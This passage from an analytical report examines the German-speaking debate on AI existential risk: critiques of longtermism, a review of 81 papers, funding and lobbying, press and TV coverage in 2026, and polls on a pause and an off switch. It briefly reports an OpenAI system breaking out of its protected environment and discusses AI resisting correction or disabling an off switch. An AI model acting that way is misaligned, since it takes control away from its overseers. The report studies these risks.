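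Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists prefer dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model, though they admit that this needs empirical research. They offer a longer chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that don't cooperate can't deal with existential threats. They call this path to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI. The chain is a good argument for protecting democracy, but it also assumes that there are existential threats to deal with.

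The third weakness is an illusion of neutrality. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so preventing it looks like a technical task, not a political one, while dignity and justice are controversial and hard to measure. The best reply is that concern about extinction can also start from rights. In the Karlsruhe review of 81 papers, Bareis and colleagues mention a proposal by Bajgar and Horenovsky to base AI safety on negative human rights, such as the rights to life and to security of the person. These rights cover threats from self-driving cars as well as from a superintelligence, and applying them requires no calculations about future generations.

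Loi and colleagues think that real dialogue is impossible as long as the longtermist framework dominates, because it will always rank extinction above everything else. This may be true of a strict longtermist, but the two camps at the Bielefeld workshop agreed on a halt to the massive scaling of AI models. AlgorithmWatch also says that longtermist ethics conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten anyone's business model. That criticism applies to a company that pays for alignment research while building ever larger models, but a ban on superintelligence would threaten the business model of every leading AI company.

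As an alternative, AlgorithmWatch proposes work on rights, power and democratic participation. It develops tools for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and aims to make the tools' limits clear and include the views of different groups. It tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation for regional elections in Germany and national ones in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. It also investigates data centres, the working conditions of people who train AI, and discrimination.

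All of this is useful, and some of it would also help against loss of control, since a company that is held accountable for small failures will probably be more careful about large ones. But a fundamental rights assessment usually starts from a particular use, so it could miss a model that is already dangerous in the laboratory, as could a law that covers only applications. Loi and colleagues promise "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" without saying what these would be, so their paper is mainly about how to set priorities. It gives reasons to distrust confident forecasts of superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think that people could control a superintelligence.

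### Assumptions behind 81 papers

The Karlsruhe review comes closer to the question of whether the risk is real. Bareis and colleagues, including Heil, who interviewed von Wendt, wanted to know what academic authors assume without saying so when they describe an AI out of control. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for texts that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates and read the remaining 188 abstracts. They judged 110 papers relevant, then dropped 29 of them on closer reading. At least two reviewers read each of the final 81.

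They asked how the papers define AI and its risks, how they deal with time and probability, and which economic, material and political conditions they mention. They looked at metaphors and exaggerations as well as arguments. Their method is interpretive, so another team might have read the same texts more kindly. They mostly report how common an assumption is in phrases such as "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" rather than in counts.

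The last column of the table compares their findings with the basic argument as von Wendt presents it.

| Assumption found by Bareis and colleagues | Example from the papers | Does the basic argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI competes with humans and will overtake them | Progress measured by chess, Go and benchmarks | No, a few skills such as planning and manipulation are enough |
| AI will become conscious or sentient | A machine that becomes aware of its own mortality | No |
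| Researchers can calculate when and how probably it will happen | A 5% chance of AGI within a few years | No, though anyone setting priorities needs a rough estimate |
| The interests of future generations come first | Humanoid robots as the "heirs" of humanity | No |
| Control is lost suddenly | AGI as a brief flash before superintelligence | Partly, because a slow loss would leave time to react |
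| Chips, energy, money and politics won't stop AI from improving | Hardly any paper discusses them | Yes, until a system can resist correction |

The argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious, the assumption that makes the literature look most like science fiction. Bareis and colleagues themselves cite a definition by the philosopher Leonard Dung that doesn't mention consciousness. It requires a system to be better than humans in strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and reasonably competent in many others.

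A related German objection is that people project their own worst qualities onto machines. Budrich and Esser observe that doomsday scenarios attribute human traits to computing capacity, above all a hunger for power and the wish to advance one's own interests against everyone else's. This describes many films well, but the theory of instrumental goals explains why a machine might seek power without any such hunger. A critic has to show what is wrong with that explanation, and this observation doesn't.

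Unlike the others, the last assumption in the table is essential to the argument. If AI stops improving before it can outwit the people in charge, nobody will lose control in von Wendt's sense. Thorstad's paper is one of the few to question this assumption, citing the physical limits on shrinking transistors, slower progress in hardware and declining returns from research. Von Wendt deals with the assumption only slightly better than most of the 81. He told Heil that competition and greed drive the companies forward, but he didn't consider what might hold them back.

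One reply is that Thorstad is arguing against the idea that AI will keep improving at a growing rate until it surpasses humans as much as humans surpass mice. The basic argument requires much less than that, and a limit that takes effect only after a system has learned to escape correction would come too late. Another reply is that events since the search in September 2024 favour those who expected AI to keep improving. In 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of its protected environment, which Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nach der Open-AI-Panne* called a warning sign. Chips, electricity or money may still run short before AI becomes uncontrollable, but shortages haven't so far stopped developers from building systems that get past their barriers.

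Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are "wishful worries", problems that it would be nice to have compared with the real miseries of the present, and not plausible futures that politicians must prioritize. This goes further than their evidence allows. The review shows that many authors argue badly, but those authors' conclusions could still be true. For example, a paper's failure to consider the supply of chips isn't evidence that chips will run out.

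The choice of databases adds to the problem. Bareis and colleagues expected strict entry standards to ensure careful arguments, and were disconcerted by what they found. They did not set out to review the blogs, books and commentaries that they say dominate this debate. They acknowledge that many critical authors seem to publish elsewhere, but so do many people who make the case for the risk. Such a search can find a proposal for robot heirs and miss *Agentic Mess*, which ends with a list of its own assumptions.

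Bareis and colleagues offer readers a checklist that is more useful than their verdict. They suggest asking whether a text switches from AI to AGI without explaining how one becomes the other, whether it presents growth as certain, whether it discusses resources and ownership, and whether the author has a financial or political interest in attracting attention. A reader could apply the same questions to a company's promise that AGI will cure cancer. Bareis and colleagues value speculation for opening up new ways of thinking, but they want it to start from firmer premises, such as the actual distribution of chips and data centres.

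### Panic, acceleration and money

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation describes the history of the debate as a contest between two stories. In the first, effective altruist billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, now a convicted criminal, paid for a public panic. The foundation says the mood changed when superintelligence failed to appear. Britain had called its 2023 meeting an AI Safety Summit, but France called its early 2025 meeting in Paris an AI Action Summit.

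The second story is about acceleration. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as capable as leading American ones but much cheaper to train. American companies then argued that regulation would let China win and that they needed copyrighted texts to keep up. The EU had adopted its AI Act only a year earlier, but the Commission was already looking for reporting duties to cut. The foundation likes neither story and wants a democratic vision focused on people.

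This is a convincing account of public moods, although the absence of superintelligence within three years of ChatGPT is weak evidence about the next ten. The account also weakens Kayser-Bril's theory. He connects the softening of the AI Act with talk of extinction, while the foundation blames the race with China. The foundation's explanation is more plausible, because competitiveness is a direct argument for relaxing the rules, whereas a politician who says that AI might kill everyone has to explain why it should have fewer rules.

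The critics also disagree about the place of existential risk in American policy. Bareis and colleagues write that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance have helped to move it to the centre. According to the foundation, the administration in which Vance serves made it clear that AI safety was a thing of the past. These claims can hardly both be right, and Andreessen is an unlikely advocate of caution, since Loi and colleagues list his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as an example of accelerationist rhetoric. Critics who group together everyone who believes in superintelligence overlook that some believers want to build it as fast as possible and others want to ban it.

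AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research. The figure is probably out of date, because a footnote in the web version of *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* cites a 2023 LessWrong overview as its source. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor the Naumann Foundation compares such sums with what others spend on research into discrimination or privacy, or with what companies spend on making AI more powerful. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say whether AI safety research is well funded overall or only better funded than its critics.

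Money can also buy access. Loi and colleagues describe how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The Naumann Foundation's best example of influence is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have introduced mandatory safety tests and made large companies liable for damage, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Both examples show that donors influenced politics, but the second is difficult to reconcile with the idea that their money serves the AI industry.

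Funding affects how much research exists and which questions researchers study, so it is a reason to check the results carefully, but it cannot make an argument false. If it could, the same objection would apply to the critics, since nearly everyone who studies AI gets money from someone with an opinion on it.

The foundation's strongest point is therefore its practical demand for more transparency about who funds research on existential risk and who advises politicians. People on both sides could support that. Germany's lobby register already provides some of this transparency, but a research institute that never lobbies the Bundestag or the government doesn't have to register, however much money it receives from abroad.

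## How do news media and the public respond to warnings of extinction?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gave German and Swiss journalists a warning that was hard to dismiss as marketing, because Coxon was giving up a job at the company and a colleague who stayed publicly agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, called Coxon's accusation correct and said the company had no plan yet.

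According to a short report by the Protestant news agency epd, *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), Coxon wrote on X that developers at Anthropic believed their technology could destroy humanity, and that the company was taking considerable risks anyway. epd added that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had also asked for slower development. Unlike Coxon, a chief executive might welcome a slowdown that also binds competitors.

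### Five scenarios, then six

On 10 September, the Swiss news site watson published *Warum die Angst vor der Superintelligenz wächst*, in which Löpfe (2026) wrote that fear of extinction by a superintelligence was growing and that various insiders were warning about the future. watson also titled the article "Wird KI die dritte Supermacht?" ("Will AI become the third superpower?"), which sounds more like world politics than human survival.

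Other journalists concentrated on how extinction might happen. In an article on the news site ntv on 16 September, Stoppel used Coxon's departure to introduce a thought experiment about a superintelligence, and mentioned that some insiders considered extinction within a few years a real risk. A week later Schmitz presented a researcher's five possible routes to disaster. On 27 September watson returned to the subject. *Wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte* (Huber, 2026) presented six possible routes and stressed that even AI developers were warning of extinction.

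Schmitz's article appeared in both the Kölnische Rundschau and the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger. Its summary says the researcher agrees with a Cologne politician but doesn't name either of them. It is unclear who the politician is or what exactly the two agree on.

Scenarios make an abstract danger easier to imagine, but they can also make it seem more probable than it is. Daniel Kahneman, who later signed an appeal about AI risk, showed with Amos Tversky in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The detailed story cannot be more likely. For example, the chance that an AI escapes control and then releases a virus cannot be greater than the chance that it escapes control.

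A list of scenarios partly corrects this mistake, because a reader who finds one route implausible can still consider the others. If five routes were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one would happen would be 4.9%. But routes to an AI takeover are not independent, because they all require a system that people can no longer correct. Anyone who rejects that step can reject the whole list.

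### Alarm and doubt from the same newsroom

On 12 September 2026, Markus Brauer asked in the Schwarzwälder Bote article *Düstere Warnungen* whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, when and how. An expert warned that people might stand in the way of an AI's goals, which is close to von Wendt's argument about instrumental goals. Six days later, in the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltuntergang durch KI*, Brauer wondered whether it was all just *Panikmache* ("scaremongering"). That newspaper's website also carried the earlier article.

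A journalist can reasonably ask both questions, but a question in a headline doesn't commit the writer to an answer, and many people never read further. Brauer's first headline was about extinction and the second was about scaremongering, so people who saw only one will remember only that idea.

Andreas Geldner's article of 10 October, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Risiko Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), has a much more hostile title. It continues with "Die KI-Gurus und ihr Gotteskomplex" ("The AI gurus and their God complex"). The summary describes the article as an analysis of a debate that has got out of hand. The newspaper labels it a *Reportage* rather than a commentary. In a *Reportage*, German journalists usually describe what they have seen and heard. The newspaper illustrated the article with a still from a *Terminator* film. The article's keywords include the American columnist Megan McArdle,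 so Geldner probably drew at least partly on the American debate.

A God complex is a personal flaw, so the title gives readers a reason to distrust the industry but not to feel safe.

In *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?*, Bergt (2026) interviewed Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology in Hamburg, for the left-wing taz on 12 October about how dangerous AI is and how it could become safer. The taz quoted Simon in a headline as saying that what people want is not what is good for them. This remark is more relevant to a chatbot that flatters its users than to a machine that nobody can stop, but a single sentence doesn't show what Simon thinks about extinction.

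The table compares the headlines and summaries of the newspaper and website articles. Most passing readers see only these, but an article's conclusion can be more careful than its headline suggests.

| Author and outlet | Date in 2026 | Whose authority the headline or summary invokes | German-speaking communicator or group named there | Position taken there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löpfe, watson | 10 September | "Various insiders" | None | Fear is growing |
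| Brauer, Schwarzwälder Bote | 12 September | "An expert" | None | Open question |
| Stoppel, ntv | 16 September | "Some insiders" | None | Shows how extinction could happen |
| Brauer, Stuttgarter Zeitung | 18 September | "Some thinkers" and "others" | None | Open question, with a promise of concrete dangers |
| Schmitz, Kölnische Rundschau | 23 September | "A researcher" and "a Cologne politician" | None | Five ways it could happen |
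| Huber, watson | 27 September | "Even the developers" | None | Six ways it could happen |
| Geldner, Stuttgarter Zeitung | 10 October | "AI gurus", mockingly | None | The debate is out of hand |
| Bergt, taz | 12 October | Judith Simon | Simon, an academic | Open question |

Only the taz interview names its expert. The other journalists use job descriptions, which leave out information that readers need if they can't check the argument themselves. An "insider" sounds well informed but may own shares in the company, and a "researcher" could be a professor in Cologne or an employee of OpenAI. These summaries don't mention von Wendt, PauseAI Germany or the local groups. Someone may still have interviewed them, but editors evidently didn't expect their names to attract readers.

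### An evening with Markus Lanz

On 20 October Markus Lanz discussed AI on his ZDF talk show, one of the best-known in Germany. ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026) lists the guests as the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, the business executive Christoph Schell, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and the columnist Sascha Lobo. ZDF announced that the episode would be about AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and about possible uses for robots.

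The press was more interested in superintelligence. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026) describes an argument about risks between the researcher, the ethicist and the digital expert. The tabloid Express chose a different moment from the same evening in *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht, muss Lanz sie unterbrechen* (2026), when Lanz interrupted an expert talking about "relatively catastrophic doomsday scenarios". The expert is presumably Buyx, the only woman among the guests. The headline doesn't show whether she thought these scenarios likely, and she may have described them in order to reject them.

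Express also reports that Lanz urgently warned of the consequences when Uszkoreit described how fast AI was developing, so the host was not neutral, at least at that point. By contrast, Ewald's (2026) article in the Berliner Morgenpost, *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat rufen*, emphasised how sharply the digital expert criticised Bill Gates's warnings about AI. The expert was probably Lobo, who had already accused those who warn of extinction of distracting from present harm.

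Three newspaper reviews of the same programme can leave readers with different impressions: a dispute among experts, a worried host, or a sceptic's attack on an American billionaire. The reviews are also not fully independent, because the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger and the Express belong to the same publishing group and introduced their reports in almost the same words.

All four guests spoke German, so the programme did not depend on foreign experts. None represented PauseAI or another group that campaigns against superintelligence, but one was a prominent critic of extinction warnings. Buyx chaired the German Ethics Council when it published its opinion on AI in 2023, and Simon helped to write that opinion. That October, at least two editors who wanted a German voice on AI risk turned to people from the Council, an institution they already knew.

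### Two broadcasters in November

On 8 November the Swiss public broadcaster SRF aired an edition of *Sternstunde Philosophie* on the AI race and what really threatens us. Barbara Bleisch interviewed the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, starting from his book on AI and fascism. According to Mühlhoff's *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie* (2026), they mainly discussed the growing ties between technology companies and the state, fascist tendencies among influential people in AI, and AI as a *Menschensortiertechnologie*, a technology for sorting people.

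These dangers don't rule out loss of control and could even make it more likely. A government that depends on a company for its administration or defence will find it harder to order that company to stop. Yet the title's *wirklich* ("really") suggests that viewers have to choose between these dangers and loss of control.

ARD, Germany's other large public broadcaster, showed a documentary that month in which leading computer scientists discussed whether AI could be humanity's last invention and the possible extinction of civilisation. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* (2026) called it perhaps the most important television documentary of the year. The article's headline quotes a Nobel laureate as saying that if human history is a day, we are probably in the last second.

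That image is ambiguous. If *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, one second of the day represents about three and a half years, slightly less than the time since ChatGPT appeared. The laureate may have meant that AI is very new, that the end is near, or both. The phrase "last invention" is also ambiguous. The British mathematician I. J. Good used it in 1965 for a machine that could take over all further inventing, provided it told people how to keep it under control. Without that condition, the machine may be the last invention because it kills the people who made it.

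### What the polls asked

Two German polls from that autumn deal directly with the risk. YouGov asked about a pause on behalf of SZ Dossier, a specialist service of the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, had its own polling company ask about extinction. It published the results on 10 November in *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026).

Three reports give figures on other worries for comparison. *Umfrage* (2026), on the site FinanzNachrichten, covers a Forsa poll for RTL and ntv about AI and democracy. Euronews' *Studie* (2026) covers jobs. IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) gives further Bitkom results and cites a study of bank customers by the consultancy Sopra Steria.

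| Subject | Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop to developing especially capable AI if experts seriously doubt that the risks can be controlled | YouGov for SZ Dossier | 11–14 September 2026 | 2,161 eligible voters | 64% for, 20% against, 17% don't know |
| AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | Bitkom | Published 10 November 2026 | 1,006 people aged 16 and over | 49% fear this |
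| AI in the wrong hands is a danger to humanity | Bitkom | As above | As above | 80% agree |
| Emergency off switch for all AI systems | Bitkom | As above | As above | 92% for |
| Stricter rules for especially capable AI | Bitkom | As above | As above | 85% for |
| AI is more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity | Bitkom | As above | As above | 56% agree |
| Misuse of AI endangers democracy | Forsa for RTL and ntv | Published September 2026 | No figure found | "A large majority" agrees, no percentage found |
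| Effect of AI on jobs | Study reported by Euronews | Published 19 September 2026 | No figure found | Fear of losses outweighs hope of new jobs |
| Bank transactions by AI agents | Sopra Steria | Undated | Customers in Europe, no number found | 94% want to approve each one |

YouGov and Bitkom both describe their polls as representative. With samples of this size, chance alone could shift YouGov's 64% by about two percentage points and Bitkom's 49% by about three. Bitkom's result is therefore not precise enough to show whether slightly more or fewer than half the population fear extinction.

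No German poll on a permanent ban on superintelligence was found, and neither of these polls covers Austria or Switzerland. pressetext's *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI* reports growing fear in the United States, but people can fear AI because of their jobs, so this finding is not comparable to Bitkom's 49%. A fair comparison between countries would require pollsters to ask the same question in each at about the same time. Whether Germans worry more about data privacy or their survival could be shown only by a survey that asks about both.

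### How the wording changes the answer

YouGov's question was conditional. Respondents supported a pause if experts had serious doubts that the risks could be controlled. Someone who believes that most experts have no such doubts could still say yes. epd left this condition out of its headline and mentioned it only in its third sentence. It also called the demand a slowdown in its summary, a pause in its headline and a temporary stop in the text, although a company can slow down without stopping.

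The condition also differs from PauseAI's demand in that it lets development continue until experts have serious doubts, whereas PauseAI wants superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that development is safe. If experts are divided, PauseAI's rule clearly forbids development, but under YouGov's wording people could still argue about how many doubtful experts are enough to stop it. The 64% figure is therefore not evidence of majority support for PauseAI's ban, though it suggests that many voters would at least listen to the case for it.

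Bitkom's figure on extinction measures fear that it could happen, so a respondent who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both truthfully say they are afraid. The available reports give neither a time frame nor the exact question. If the interviewers read out statements and asked whether people agreed, the figures may also be somewhat too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear.

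The 92% support for an off switch is even harder to interpret. *Not-Aus für KI*, in the outlet manage it, reports support above 90% in every age group. A switch sounds sensible and has no obvious drawbacks, so there is hardly any reason to refuse it. Fewer people would probably agree if the question mentioned a drawback, such as hospitals losing their software when somebody presses the button. Another premise of the existential risk argument is that a sufficiently capable AI could prevent people from using the switch. People who fear this and people who think a switch would solve the problem would both say yes.

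In the survey, 49% of respondents fear extinction and 56% see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, so at least 5% must hold both views. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures are 61% and 49%, so the overlap is at least 10%. The two views can be consistent, because a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still be afraid of a small chance that it kills everyone. A headline writer could accurately report the same survey as a story about fear or about hope.

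Changing who causes the harm makes a bigger difference. While 80% worry about AI in the wrong hands, 49% worry about AI acting on its own. This resembles critics' view that people are the real danger, but the two questions also differ in severity, since something can be "a danger to humanity" without wiping it out. A fairer test would ask people how likely it is that criminals using AI could kill everyone, and ask the same about an AI acting alone.

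When asked about systems that plan, decide and act independently, 49% of respondents were mainly worried and 47% mainly confident. Confidence was more common among 16- to 29-year-olds (58%) than among those aged 65 and over (34%). Young people were also much less likely to fear extinction (34%). They may understand the technology better or have grown used to it, but the poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

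### From voters to politicians

Support for a conditional pause crosses party lines. According to epd, it was 72% among Green supporters, 70% among Social Democrats, 67% among people who had voted for the Left Party, 63% among supporters of the conservative CDU/CSU, and 61% among supporters of the far-right AfD. Men were more likely than women to oppose a pause (24% versus 16%).

The poll result is encouraging for PauseAI, since no major party would have to defy its own supporters to back a pause. But a poll doesn't show how much people care. Someone may support a pause and still vote based on rents or pensions, so a politician loses no votes by doing little. None of the statements by Merz, Wildberger and Steinmeier that PauseAI collected promises a ban, which fits this situation.

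The industry has also adopted the language of safety. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called the fear of extinction a call to action and said that safety must now come into focus alongside performance. In remarks quoted by manage it, he praised AISI Deutschland, the federal government's AI safety institute, which would give Germany the kind of institution Britain has had since 2023. Wintergerst blamed the loss of trust on both "theoretical alarmism" and numerous security incidents. The first explanation suggests that people are too worried, while the second suggests that their distrust is a response to real problems. Bitkom is a trade association whose members sell AI, so it has reason to prefer the first explanation, which makes Wintergerst's mention of security incidents notable.

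### Did the attention reach the smaller groups?

No figures were found comparing the audience or membership of any specialised German channel or group before and after Coxon's resignation. PauseAI Germany's membership figure dates from January, and the only follower count for von Wendt's YouTube channel is from its first year. The comparison could have been made if someone had recorded the public counts in August and November.

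Smaller media did cover the story, though not always as campaigners would have liked. Pfeiffer illustrated the article for his podcast with a cartoon of a man in a suit shining a torch on a small, harmless AI cube, which casts the shadow of a giant robot on the wall. The torch has a rising share price on it. The cartoon illustrates the theory that such warnings are marketing, and it reached an audience that had come to hear about extinction.

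Far more people hold this opinion than act on it. Germany has about 60 million eligible voters, so 64% is roughly 38 million people, but PauseAI's rally in Berlin on 1 November drew about 90. Most people who support a cause never demonstrate for it, and many of the 38 million have probably never heard of PauseAI.

The groups may also be looking for supporters in the wrong places. People over 65 are the most afraid of extinction, but most local AI safety groups work in English and meet near universities. PauseAI, which needs voters, might find a more receptive audience among pensioners.
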